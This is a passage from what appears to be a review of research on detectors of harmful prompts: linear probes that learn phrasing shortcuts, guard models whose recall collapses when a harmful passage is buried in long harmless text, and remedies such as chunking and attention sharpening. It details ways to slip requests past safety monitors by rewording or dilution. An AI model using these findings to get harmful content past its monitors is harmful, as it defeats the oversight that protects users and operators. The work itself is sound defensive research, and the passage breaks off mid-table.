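|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
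| Qwen2.5-72B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |

One Gemma-3-27B probe was 99.4% accurate on familiar collections, but it flagged none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and a tenth of the harmless prompts in Dolly. In 9 of the 14 combinations of language model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly. Too high a threshold would lower both shares but would not normally reverse their order, so these probes had probably learned a rule that tended to rate Dolly's harmless prompts as more harmful than HarmBench's harmful ones.

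The form of the prompts may explain this. Judging by its name, ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca has instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe that learned to flag questions would pass the harmful instructions in AdvBench and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their controls also point to phrasing.

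### What the controls rule out

As a first control, the researchers replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which sees only how often words or short runs of words occur in a prompt. It works like the earlier calculation with a threatening phrase and a forum layout, but with one factor for each word:

odds(harm | words) = odds(harm) × ∏ P(wordᵢ | harmful) / P(wordᵢ | harmless).

On held-out prompts from familiar collections, the word-count classifiers were right 84–100% of the time, and mostly above 95%. High accuracy on such a test is therefore no evidence that a probe has picked up the meaning of the requests. The probe may still have used meaning, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows the same weakness in linear probes for concepts more generally, as these probes often score well while relying on shortcut cues.

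In a more direct control, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests by replacing the dangerous terms with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". If the probes trained on the original collections were detecting harm, they should have classified the rewritten requests as harmless. Instead, they flagged 63–92% of them as harmful across three language models and four collections.

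This shows that the probes did not need harmful content to flag a prompt. However, GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original terms, and people don't usually write "make a bread". A language model might process such a sentence as a garbled version of the dangerous one, and the flag would then partly reflect the original meaning.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to paraphrase the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence patterns. The table shows the effect for HarmBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

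| Language model | Correct verdicts, original test | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The paraphrases kept the harmless subject matter, so the subject cannot have triggered the flags on the cleaned prompts. The most likely cause is the phrasing, although paraphrasing would also have smoothed out the odd sentences. Every prompt in the last two columns is harmless, so the restored accuracy reflects only fewer false alarms. A probe that passed anything in an unfamiliar phrasing would do equally well. The evidence that new phrasing causes misses is the low recall on HarmBench and AdvBench, where the topics may also have changed.

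The last control used harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The questions came from XSTest, a collection made to reveal excessive caution, and the probes flagged 40–80% of them. Alarming words can evidently contribute to a flag even when a prompt is harmless. However, many of these prompts are also short how-to questions, as the harmful training prompts may be, so the result does not separate the effect of trigger words from that of format.

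False alarms at this level are avoidable. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 score of 92.91 out of 100 on XSTest for a small guard trained to judge prompts and explain its verdicts. It usually had fewer false alarms than a version trained on verdicts alone.

### Whether the activations contain a notion of harm

Wang and colleagues tested whether a different probe would have performed better. Across three models, recall on AdvBench was 23–33% for probes on the first layer, 32–46% for the middle layer and 34–43% for the last. Replacing their standard classifier, a support vector machine, with logistic regression or a small neural network made little difference on the cleaned prompts. But all of these probes were trained on the same sort of data, so they would have encountered the same shortcut cues.

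The researchers also asked three of the language models whether each prompt was malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5–99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts. When asked, Gemma-3-4B labelled 98.5% of HarmBench prompts malicious, while the two probes on the same model flagged 7.5% and 29.5%.

A language model computes its answer from its activations, so by the time it answers, the activations must contain enough information to tell these requests apart. The probes' failure on new collections therefore does not show that the models fail to represent harm. The training data may have allowed the probe to separate the examples by phrasing alone, or the information may be somewhere a simple probe on one layer cannot read it. The model may also compute whether a request is harmful only when asked.

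Wang and colleagues plotted the activations and found that harmful prompts and their cleaned versions fell into the same clusters. They take this as a sign that structure influences the activations more than meaning does. But the plots used principal component analysis, which shows the directions in which activations vary most. If harmful and harmless prompts differ along a direction with less variation, the plots could miss the difference and a probe could still detect it.

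Training on better data is one way to test the first possibility. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on all of XSTest, which pairs its 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones that use similar alarming words, so the probes could no longer simply rely on those words to identify harm. Probes on four language models had an AUC of 0.88–0.93 on kinds of prompt held out of training, while the best text-only classifier had 0.73. The activations thus contained information about harm that a simple text classifier could not extract from the wording.

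The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, another collection of harmful requests and requests that only sound harmful. The probes had an AUC of 0.67–0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and 29–42% of those that only sounded harmful. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation process. Thresholds set to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

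A larger and more varied training set can improve results. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training examples in different tones, lengths, languages and styles, and the researchers removed examples that a word-count classifier could sort by giveaway words. On six collections from other sources, the probes ranked conversations by how high the stakes were about as well as medium-sized language models given instructions or extra training for the task.

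With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe found 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language model. High-stakes conversations can include innocent medical consultations, so the study does not measure recall on harmful requests. It is more useful as evidence against the general claim that probes cannot generalise. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used significantly improved its performance.

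### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful collection, which makes shortcuts especially easy to learn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines whether the problem persists when the training data come from many sources. Its benchmark combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, several kinds of attack on chatbots and AI agents, and harmless material such as office emails.

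Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts together and divides them into five parts. Each part serves once as the test set while the classifier trains on the other four, so prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation instead trains on all the datasets except one and tests on that one, repeating until each has been the test set once. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds.

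| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole datasets held out | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The differences are those Fomin reports, although the two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B are actually 16.9 points apart. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B put a malicious and a harmless prompt in the wrong order in 0.4% of pairs, which rose to 8.8% when whole datasets were held out. On the six datasets that came with their own test sets, the usual test overstated accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

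Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Any feature that reveals which of these datasets a prompt came from also reveals its label, so a detector can use it as a shortcut. A separate classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time. However, there was also a 12.5-point gap on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so the single-label datasets don't fully explain the problem.

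Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. When Fomin removed 14 internal features that seemed tied to particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing directions that identify the dataset, changed the results by −1.75 to +0.7 points. Removing those directions made results worse overall, which suggests that they also carry some information about harm.

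The gap does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar wording. Holding out a dataset may remove the only training examples of one kind of attack, and misses on that attack would then be misses on new content. The overall AUC also compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so differences in their score scales may account for part of the drop.

Holding out HarmBench or AdvBench comes closer to testing known harm in new words, because other harmful requests stay in the training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, recall was 42.8% for HarmBench and 90.8% for AdvBench. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model reached at most 29.0% and 41.7%. The wider range of training data probably helped, although the two studies also differ in other details.

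Fomin's comparison of methods supports the view that the probe missed information that the language model could use. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 69.7% of plain harmful requests, with false alarms on 6.8% of harmless prompts. When prompted to classify the requests itself, the same model flagged 85.8%, with 4.4% false alarms. LlamaGuard, which Meta trained to detect such requests, flagged 97.4%, with 3.0% false alarms. LlamaGuard's result is not a leave-one-dataset-out figure, because Meta may have trained it on similar requests.

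### Adding an instruction before the probe reads

If a language model judges harm better when asked to, it might help to ask before the probe reads the model's activations. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and lets the model reply to the original message, so the user sees no difference.

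The researchers tested this on three language models with 13 datasets, holding out one at a time. Nine datasets contained malicious prompts, and the researchers compared each of these with the same pool of harmless prompts. The instruction raised AUC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and malicious dataset. The average gain was 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already strong. On Llama, average AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.936, which cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs by a little over a third, from 10.2% to 6.4%.

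Other added texts helped to show which part of the instruction mattered. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Added instruction | AUC, HarmBench | Recall on HarmBench at 1% false alarms | Average change in AUC, nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.809 | 24.2% | – |
| Read the message carefully | 0.884 | 20.8% | −0.4 points |
| Classify as A or B | 0.900 | 4.5% | +3.6 points |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.911 | 44.8% | +3.8 points |

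Meaningless labels raised the average AUC almost as much as "malicious" and "benign" did. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification improves the ranking, whatever the labels. On HarmBench, though, the instruction to read carefully produced most of the gain by itself. That instruction's average effect was close to zero because a large drop on the Mosscap dataset (from 0.828 to 0.634) cancelled out the gains on others.

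Meaningful labels mattered more at a strict threshold. With the labels A and B, recall on HarmBench fell to 4.5% despite the high AUC, because a few harmless prompts scored above nearly all the harmful ones. With "malicious" and "benign", recall rose to 44.8%, but the probe still missed more than half of the harmful requests.

David and Fomin argue that the result with A and B answers the concern about trigger words, since that instruction contains no words about harm. The instruction's wording therefore can't explain the gain. But the users' prompts still contain trigger words, and the researchers did not repeat the tests with cleaned prompts or with harmless questions that sound alarming. They do not claim that the improved probe detects harm itself.

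### Matched harmless examples

Changing the training data is a more direct way to remove a known shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* for probes that detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in an email, file or web page for an AI agent to read. In the usual training data, these instructions appear at predictable points in a conversation and make the text longer. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length, and none of the text, achieved an AUC of 0.91–0.98 on the usual test.

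The researchers added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. One was the same conversation at the same point without the planted instruction, and the other had a harmless notice in the same formatting. Position and formatting then predicted the label poorly. Across six language models, in applications seen during training, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on the unaltered conversations and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the formatted notices. The improvement came from the training data, since the type of classifier stayed the same.

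In unfamiliar applications, false alarms stayed low, but recall depended on the language model. At the default threshold, the new probes flagged a median of 58% of planted instructions written in plain text, while probes trained in the usual way flagged 95%. The new probes were still better at ranking these cases above matching harmless ones (an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78), so much of the lost recall comes from lower scores in new applications, not poorer discrimination. An operator could recover some of that recall by setting the threshold on harmless traffic from the new application.

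### Detectors that look for signs of an attack

Commercial products can depend on form in a similar way. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark for systems that screen requests to chatbots. It includes about 30 plainly worded dangerous requests in each of 11 categories. The table shows the share of these requests that each of four systems flagged in some of the categories.

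| System | Hacking | Physical harm | Fraud | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.0% | 79.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4 with a simple instruction | 96.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 100.0% |

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard missed nearly all of these requests. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post by the BELLS team, reports that most of the specialised systems recognised a harmful question only when it was written as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They also flagged harmless questions written that way, including one asking for a hot chocolate recipe.

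Developers built the tested versions of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard to detect attacks, and a plain question about a weapon is not an attack in that sense. The blog post argues against this objection that a misuse filter in real use has to handle the whole range of threats. That is a good reason not to rely on these products alone, but it does not make their misses shortcut learning. If the training labels meant "attack" and "no attack", the usual marks of an attack were part of what the detectors were supposed to learn. Llama Guard 4 is a fairer test because Meta designed it to judge content, and GPT-4 did better than it in 10 of the 11 categories.

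More recent guard models have closed that gap. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, testing each specialised one only on the task it was built for. On 1,100 plainly harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, the guard model Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and wrongly flagged 0.3%, and the difference in the share caught was not statistically significant. Dedicated jailbreak detectors still responded strongly to how a request was written. Their median false alarm rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks was 50.4%, against 14.2% for general models.

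The first run of this benchmark also contained a shortcut. A small Mistral model was well ahead, with a recall of about 97%, and the researchers suspected that it was recognizing the style of another Mistral model, which had written 380 of the harmful requests. After they had a different model paraphrase those requests, the small model's recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

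## A harmful passage inside a long harmless text

A prompt detector that relies on phrasing can miss a harmful request that has been reworded. Guard models also miss requests whose wording is unchanged if enough harmless text surrounds them. Chen and colleagues found that recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points as texts grew from about 250 to 32,000 words. They ran further experiments to find the cause and tested two remedies.

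### Recall as the text grows

The researchers drew short passages, each labelled harmful or harmless, from 17 public test collections. Some passages were requests to a chatbot and others were a chatbot's replies. The researchers placed each passage in text from English Wikipedia, at the beginning, the end or one of three points in between. They made 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless texts at each of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words.

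To keep harmful material out of the filler, Chen and colleagues first ran the Wikipedia text through several guard models and discarded every piece that any of them flagged. Guard models readily classify the remaining text as safe, so it may bias their verdicts towards "safe" more than ordinary writing would.

The table gives recall for some of the 15 configurations, with false alarm rates at the shortest and longest lengths.

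| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | False alarms, 250 and 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 18.9%, 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 32.8%, 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 15.3%, 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 56.5% | 44.5% | 39.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% | 3.6%, 1.1% |
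| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3%, 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 16.3%, 43.1% |

WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard did about equally well on short texts. At 32,000 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught more than two-thirds of the harmful texts, while WildGuard caught two out of 2,200.

Part of WildGuard's collapse comes from outputs with no readable verdict, which made up 39.7% of its outputs at the longest length. The researchers counted each of these as wrong, which also explains the jump in false alarms. The totals imply that between 37% and 69% of the harmful texts received an unreadable answer. An operator could treat such answers as flags, so whether they lead to missed harmful texts depends on the rest of the system. But WildGuard clearly labeled at least 31% of the harmful texts "safe".

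As with LlamaGuard3, a lower threshold would recover only part of the recall that Qwen3Guard lost. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting as safe. The strict setting at 32,000 words had slightly more false alarms than the loose setting at 250 words (4.8% against 3.6%), yet its recall was 23 points lower.

### Dilution and length

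Adding filler lengthens the text and reduces the harmful passage's share of it. Dilution is the passage's loss of influence on the verdict as that share shrinks. To separate dilution from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts that grew just as long but consisted entirely of copies of the harmful passage.

When the filler was harmless text, average recall fell from 76.0% at 250 words to 25.1% at 32,000. When the harmful passage was repeated instead, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5% over the same range. These averages count each of the 13 models once, using the strict setting for models that have two. The second drop is about a third of the first, so if the effects of length and dilution add up, dilution accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop with harmless filler.

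However, repetition not only removes dilution but also puts the same evidence throughout the text, and recall depends on where the evidence appears. For harmful requests in Wikipedia filler, recall was higher at the two ends than in the middle, by 6.7 points at 250 words and 30.9 points at 16,000 words. The passage takes up the same share of the text in any position, so simple dilution cannot explain this gap. Since the repeated texts have harmful content at both ends, they may understate how much length affects the detection of a single passage.

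Another way to change the share is to vary the length of the relevant passage and keep the rest the same. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, gave seven general language models questions along with a passage containing the answer and a fixed set of distracting documents, about 20,000 tokens in all. The models did worse when the passage was short, even though nearly all the short passages were enough to answer the question when given alone. This fits the dilution account, but the longer passages also contained more explanation, which may itself have helped.

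Researchers disagree about whether length by itself affects the performance of general language models. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of essays into exam problems. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they replaced the essays with blank space, or hid the filler from the model but kept the gap it left.

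In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes the last of these tests. Liu's models had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. Hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral filler lowered one small model's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Hiding text in this way therefore evidently reduces accuracy by itself. However, blank space also lowered the same model's accuracy on exam questions, so length may still matter for tasks that require reasoning.

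Liu's main result looks hard to reconcile with the guard models' failures. The small model found the code 96–100% of the time in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 11–21% of the time when the filler was similar statements about codes. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. If only competing statements matter, harmless Wikipedia text should not affect a guard model.

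Filler probably affects the two tasks differently. Liu's question specifies the item to find, and random words are irrelevant to it. A guard model has to give one verdict on the whole text, and each harmless paragraph is some evidence for "safe". Wikipedia filler would then count against the harmful passage being detected, even though the two never contradict each other.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such a pull in a more natural setting. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to a user's request before answering. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the verdicts of five guard models with and without the passages. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, and 72% of those changes turned a correct flag into a miss. For 1,569 harmless requests from collections that test for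 excessive caution, about 14% of verdicts changed, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. The documents pushed verdicts towards "safe" for both harmful and harmless requests, which is a shift in criterion.

A single document caused most of the changes, and adding up to ten caused few more. She and colleagues conclude that the amount of text is unlikely to be the main cause. However, dilution would also produce much of this pattern. A 15-word request makes up about 8% of the text after one 170-word document is added and about 1% after ten, so the first document accounts for nearly all of the drop in its share. Still, Chen and colleagues found that recall kept falling well beyond that point. For requests, it was 73.7% when the harmful passage made up at least half of the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

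A few guards fail on long texts simply because they don't process the whole text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guard that compares each input with stored examples, and finds that one of its components discards everything after the first 256 tokens, so harmful content after that point cannot affect the component's output.

### From attention to score to verdict

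Language models combine information from different parts of a text through attention. Each layer of the model contains several attention heads. When the model is about to give its verdict, a head assigns every token in the input a score s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The head's output is an average of information from all the tokens, using these weights. Since the sum in the denominator includes every token, adding text reduces the weight on the existing tokens even if each new token scores low.

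Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens, and an attention head gives each of them 20 times the weight of a neutral token. In a text of 250 tokens, the passage counts as 100 × 20 = 2,000 and the 150 neutral tokens count as 150, so the passage gets 2,000 / 2,150, or 93%, of the attention. In a text of 32,000 tokens, the 31,900 neutral tokens reduce the passage's share to 2,000 / 33,900, or 6%, although the head still gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a neutral one. If copies of the passage filled the text, the harmful share would be 100% at any length.

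In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that this dilution is unavoidable when attention scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token's weight in a text of n tokens can exceed exp(δ) / n. In the example, exp(δ) is 20, so the 100 harmful tokens can receive at most 6.25% of the attention at 32,000 tokens. To keep them at their original 93%, the head would have to give each one about 4,250 times the weight of a harmless token.

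Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guard models. As the texts grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the share of attention on the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers, fell to between a third and a fifth of its original size. This decline is milder than the example's, as expected from an average over heads with very different preferences. The lost attention went to the filler. In the texts made of repeated copies, attention on the harmful content was higher at 32,000 words than at 250.

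The scores behind the verdict changed in the same way. Harmless filler shrank the average gap between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" in all six models, and in several models the gap fell below the cut-off of zero for many harmful texts. Repeated copies did not consistently shrink the gap.

The researchers then calculated correlations across 48 combinations of model and length. After controlling for length, they found a correlation of 0.65 between attention and score, 0.83 between score and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The correlation between score and recall is unsurprising, because the score determines the verdict. The correlation between attention and score is more informative, because it shows that the two vary together for reasons other than a shared trend with length. Attention may cause the change in score, or some other difference between the models may affect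 both. Chen and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their explanation, not as proof of causation.

Two interventions test causation more directly, using texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words. In the first, the researchers hid all the filler, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Shortening the visible text doesn't explain this gain by itself, because when they hid the passage instead and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards flagged only 24.0% of the texts. Since nothing harmful was visible in those texts, the flags suggest that some of the original 47.8% may also have been flagged for the wrong reason, or that hiding text disrupts guard models as it did Liu's.

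In the second intervention, the researchers increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured harmful tokens over filler at every length. Multiplying this attention by two, four and eight raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict. But even an eightfold increase recovered only a small part of the lost recall, so the experiment does not show that these heads account for most of the failure.

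Liu's measurements suggest that errors rise steeply once the share of attention on the relevant statement falls below a threshold. In one model, the threshold was about 0.35, and accuracy hardly suffered above it. If guard models behave similarly, this may be why WildGuard kept most of its recall up to 1,000 words but had lost nearly all of it by 4,000.

### Judging the text in chunks

The simplest remedy is to cut the text into chunks, which restores the harmful passage's share of the attention. Chen and colleagues used chunks of 64 to 512 words, ran the guard on each one separately, and flagged the whole text if the guard flagged any chunk. In the example above, the passage again gets 93% of the attention in a 250-token chunk that contains all of it. Averaging the results over all the chunks would dilute the passage again.

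The other remedy, attention sharpening, changes the selected heads and leaves the text whole. It divides a head's scores by a number below 1 before converting them into weights, which widens the differences between tokens. Dividing by 0.5 turns a 20-to-1 ratio between two tokens' weights into 400 to 1. The 100-token passage would then receive 56% of the attention in a 32,000-token text, up from 6%. This works without anyone marking the harmful passage in advance, as long as the heads already give it more weight per token than the surrounding text.

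The best chunk size and degree of sharpening varied with text length. The researchers therefore used 70% of the passages to choose settings for each guard at each length, separately for requests and replies. They tested these settings on the other 30%, applying the remedy only to texts that the guard had initially judged harmless. The table gives averages for six guards.

| Method | F1, all lengths | False alarm rate | Text processed at 32,000 words |
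|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.649 | 16.9% | 1 × |
| Chunks | 0.820 | 29.4% | 2.9 × |
| Sharpened attention | 0.764 | 21.9% | 1.8 × |

Chunking helped most on the longest texts, raising the average F1 at 32,000 words from 0.402 to 0.794. It helped some models far more than others. LlamaGuard3's F1 over all lengths rose from 0.500 to 0.774, while PolyGuard, which already handled long texts better, improved only from 0.808 to 0.828. Sharpening helped less but added fewer false alarms. It requires access to the model's internal computations, so customers of a closed commercial guard cannot use it.

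False alarms rise with length because one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole text, so each added chunk is another chance for a mistake. With 64-word chunks, the false alarm rate was 21.8% for texts of four chunks and 75.5% for texts of 512 chunks. A false alarm rate of 0.23% per added chunk would produce this increase if the errors were independent. Ordinary long documents might set off even more false alarms, because the filler had passed the filter described earlier. Larger chunks reduce the problem. With 512-word chunks, the rate rose from 14.2% to 34.9% over the same range of lengths.

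Fixed chunks can also cut a harmful passage in two. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that uses overlapping windows, so a passage at the edge of one window falls inside the next. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, a text of 10,000 tokens takes about four passes through the model. Overlap does not help when the innocent explanation is far from the passage, as when a court report introduces a threat several pages before quoting it. A guard that receives only the quotation would probably flag it.

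Rewriting the instructions takes less work, but She and colleagues had little success with it. They told the guard models to ignore any retrieved documents and judge only the request. Fewer verdicts changed in three of the five models, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes turned correct flags into misses. Letting one model reason longer reduced the share of changed verdicts on requests by about half a percentage point.

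Sharpening has had a larger effect in document search. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to pick the right document from a collection in its input. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual attention heads still ranked that document first more often than the model gave it as its answer. Sharpening attention as the collection grew, and limiting how many documents some layers used, raised the share of correct answers on one test from 0.2% to 20.0%. So the information was partly available in the model before the change, as it appears to be in the guard models.

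### Other filler and other models

Wikipedia's style could have caused some of the guards' misses. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three other kinds of filler: real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia.

| Filler | Recall at 250 words | Recall at 32,000 words | F1, guard alone | F1, chunks | F1, sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 27.3% | 0.470 | 0.710 | 0.590 |
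| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% | 0.679 | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| Chinese | 71.7% | 38.7% | 0.574 | 0.741 | 0.679 |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points, and both remedies helped with all three kinds of filler. Each recall figure comes from six guards classifying about 50 harmful texts. That is too few texts to rank the three kinds of filler reliably, but enough to show that the failure does not depend on encyclopedia prose or English filler.

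General language models also miss harmful sentences in long inputs. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested versions of Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, numbered them, and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. This is harder than classifying the text as a whole, because the model must locate the harm.

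When the models were given one sentence at a time, they missed few harmful sentences but flagged far too many harmless ones. Llama-3 caught 98.4% of the toxic comments, but it flagged 37.5% of all comments when only 10.8% were toxic. When given a long list, the models flagged a proportion much closer to the true share of harmful sentences. Part of the drop in recall from single sentences to lists is therefore due to a stricter threshold for flagging.

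To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Recall and precision both fell. The models still listed about as many sentences as were harmful, but more of the sentences they listed were harmless. They had become worse at telling which sentences were harmful, or perhaps at matching sentences to their numbers, which the experiment did not test separately. If they had only become more cautious, they would have listed fewer sentences.

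Explicit abuse was easier to find than implicit abuse in both settings. The general models mostly did best when the harmful sentences came in the first third of the list and worst when they came in the last third, while the guard models did worst when they came in the middle.

### How far inserted passages represent real documents

Chen and colleagues built their long texts artificially, as did Ghorbanpour and Fraser, so that they could change one factor at a time. The results are good evidence of why guards fail, but weaker evidence of how often they fail on documents that people actually write.

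In a real document, a harmful passage is usually connected to the text around it. Chen and colleagues partly tested this by choosing filler on the same topic as the passage, which raised recall by 1.7 to 4.5 points over random filler, depending on length. For guards that judge chatbots' replies, She and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction, with related documents changing more verdicts than random ones in four of five models. Topic seems to matter much less than the amount of filler, but there is more to a coherent document than a shared topic. A real author may build up to a harmful request over several paragraphs or return to it later, which would give a guard more evidence than an isolated passage.

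Artificial tests can also be too easy. Gollapudi and colleagues point to a search model with nearly perfect published results on a standard test that hides a sentence in unrelated text. On real search questions with 10,000 documents, the model found the right document only 16.0% of the time. Many of the other documents resembled the right one, just as passages in a real discussion of violence may resemble a threat. The filler in the guards' tests contained few such passages, because the filter had removed whatever looked harmful.

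The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers assume that a harmful passage keeps its label wherever they put it. That is reasonable for a request to a chatbot, which may act on an instruction anywhere in its input. It is less certain for a passage of abuse in the middle of an encyclopedia article, which a human reader might take for a quotation or an example, so some of the counted misses could be defensible. The average recall of 25% at 32,000 words therefore doesn't estimate how many harmful long documents a platform would catch. That would require long texts from real use, labeled by people who had read them in full.

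## How combining scores can hide a short harmful passage

In a guard model, a harmful passage loses influence somewhere among many attention heads. Many probes score each token separately and then merge the scores into one result, so the passage can lose influence in that single merging step, which is easy to check by hand. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several merging rules in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and their findings informed the probes that Google runs on its public Gemini models.

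The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests resemble the everyday questions of security staff, so false alarms are a constant risk. Apart from 41 longer conversations, all 3,175 training examples were short prompts.

### From token scores to a verdict

For each token j, the probe combines the activations into a score sⱼ, which is positive when they suggest harm. It then merges the scores of all n tokens by one of these rules:

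| Rule | Score of the whole text |
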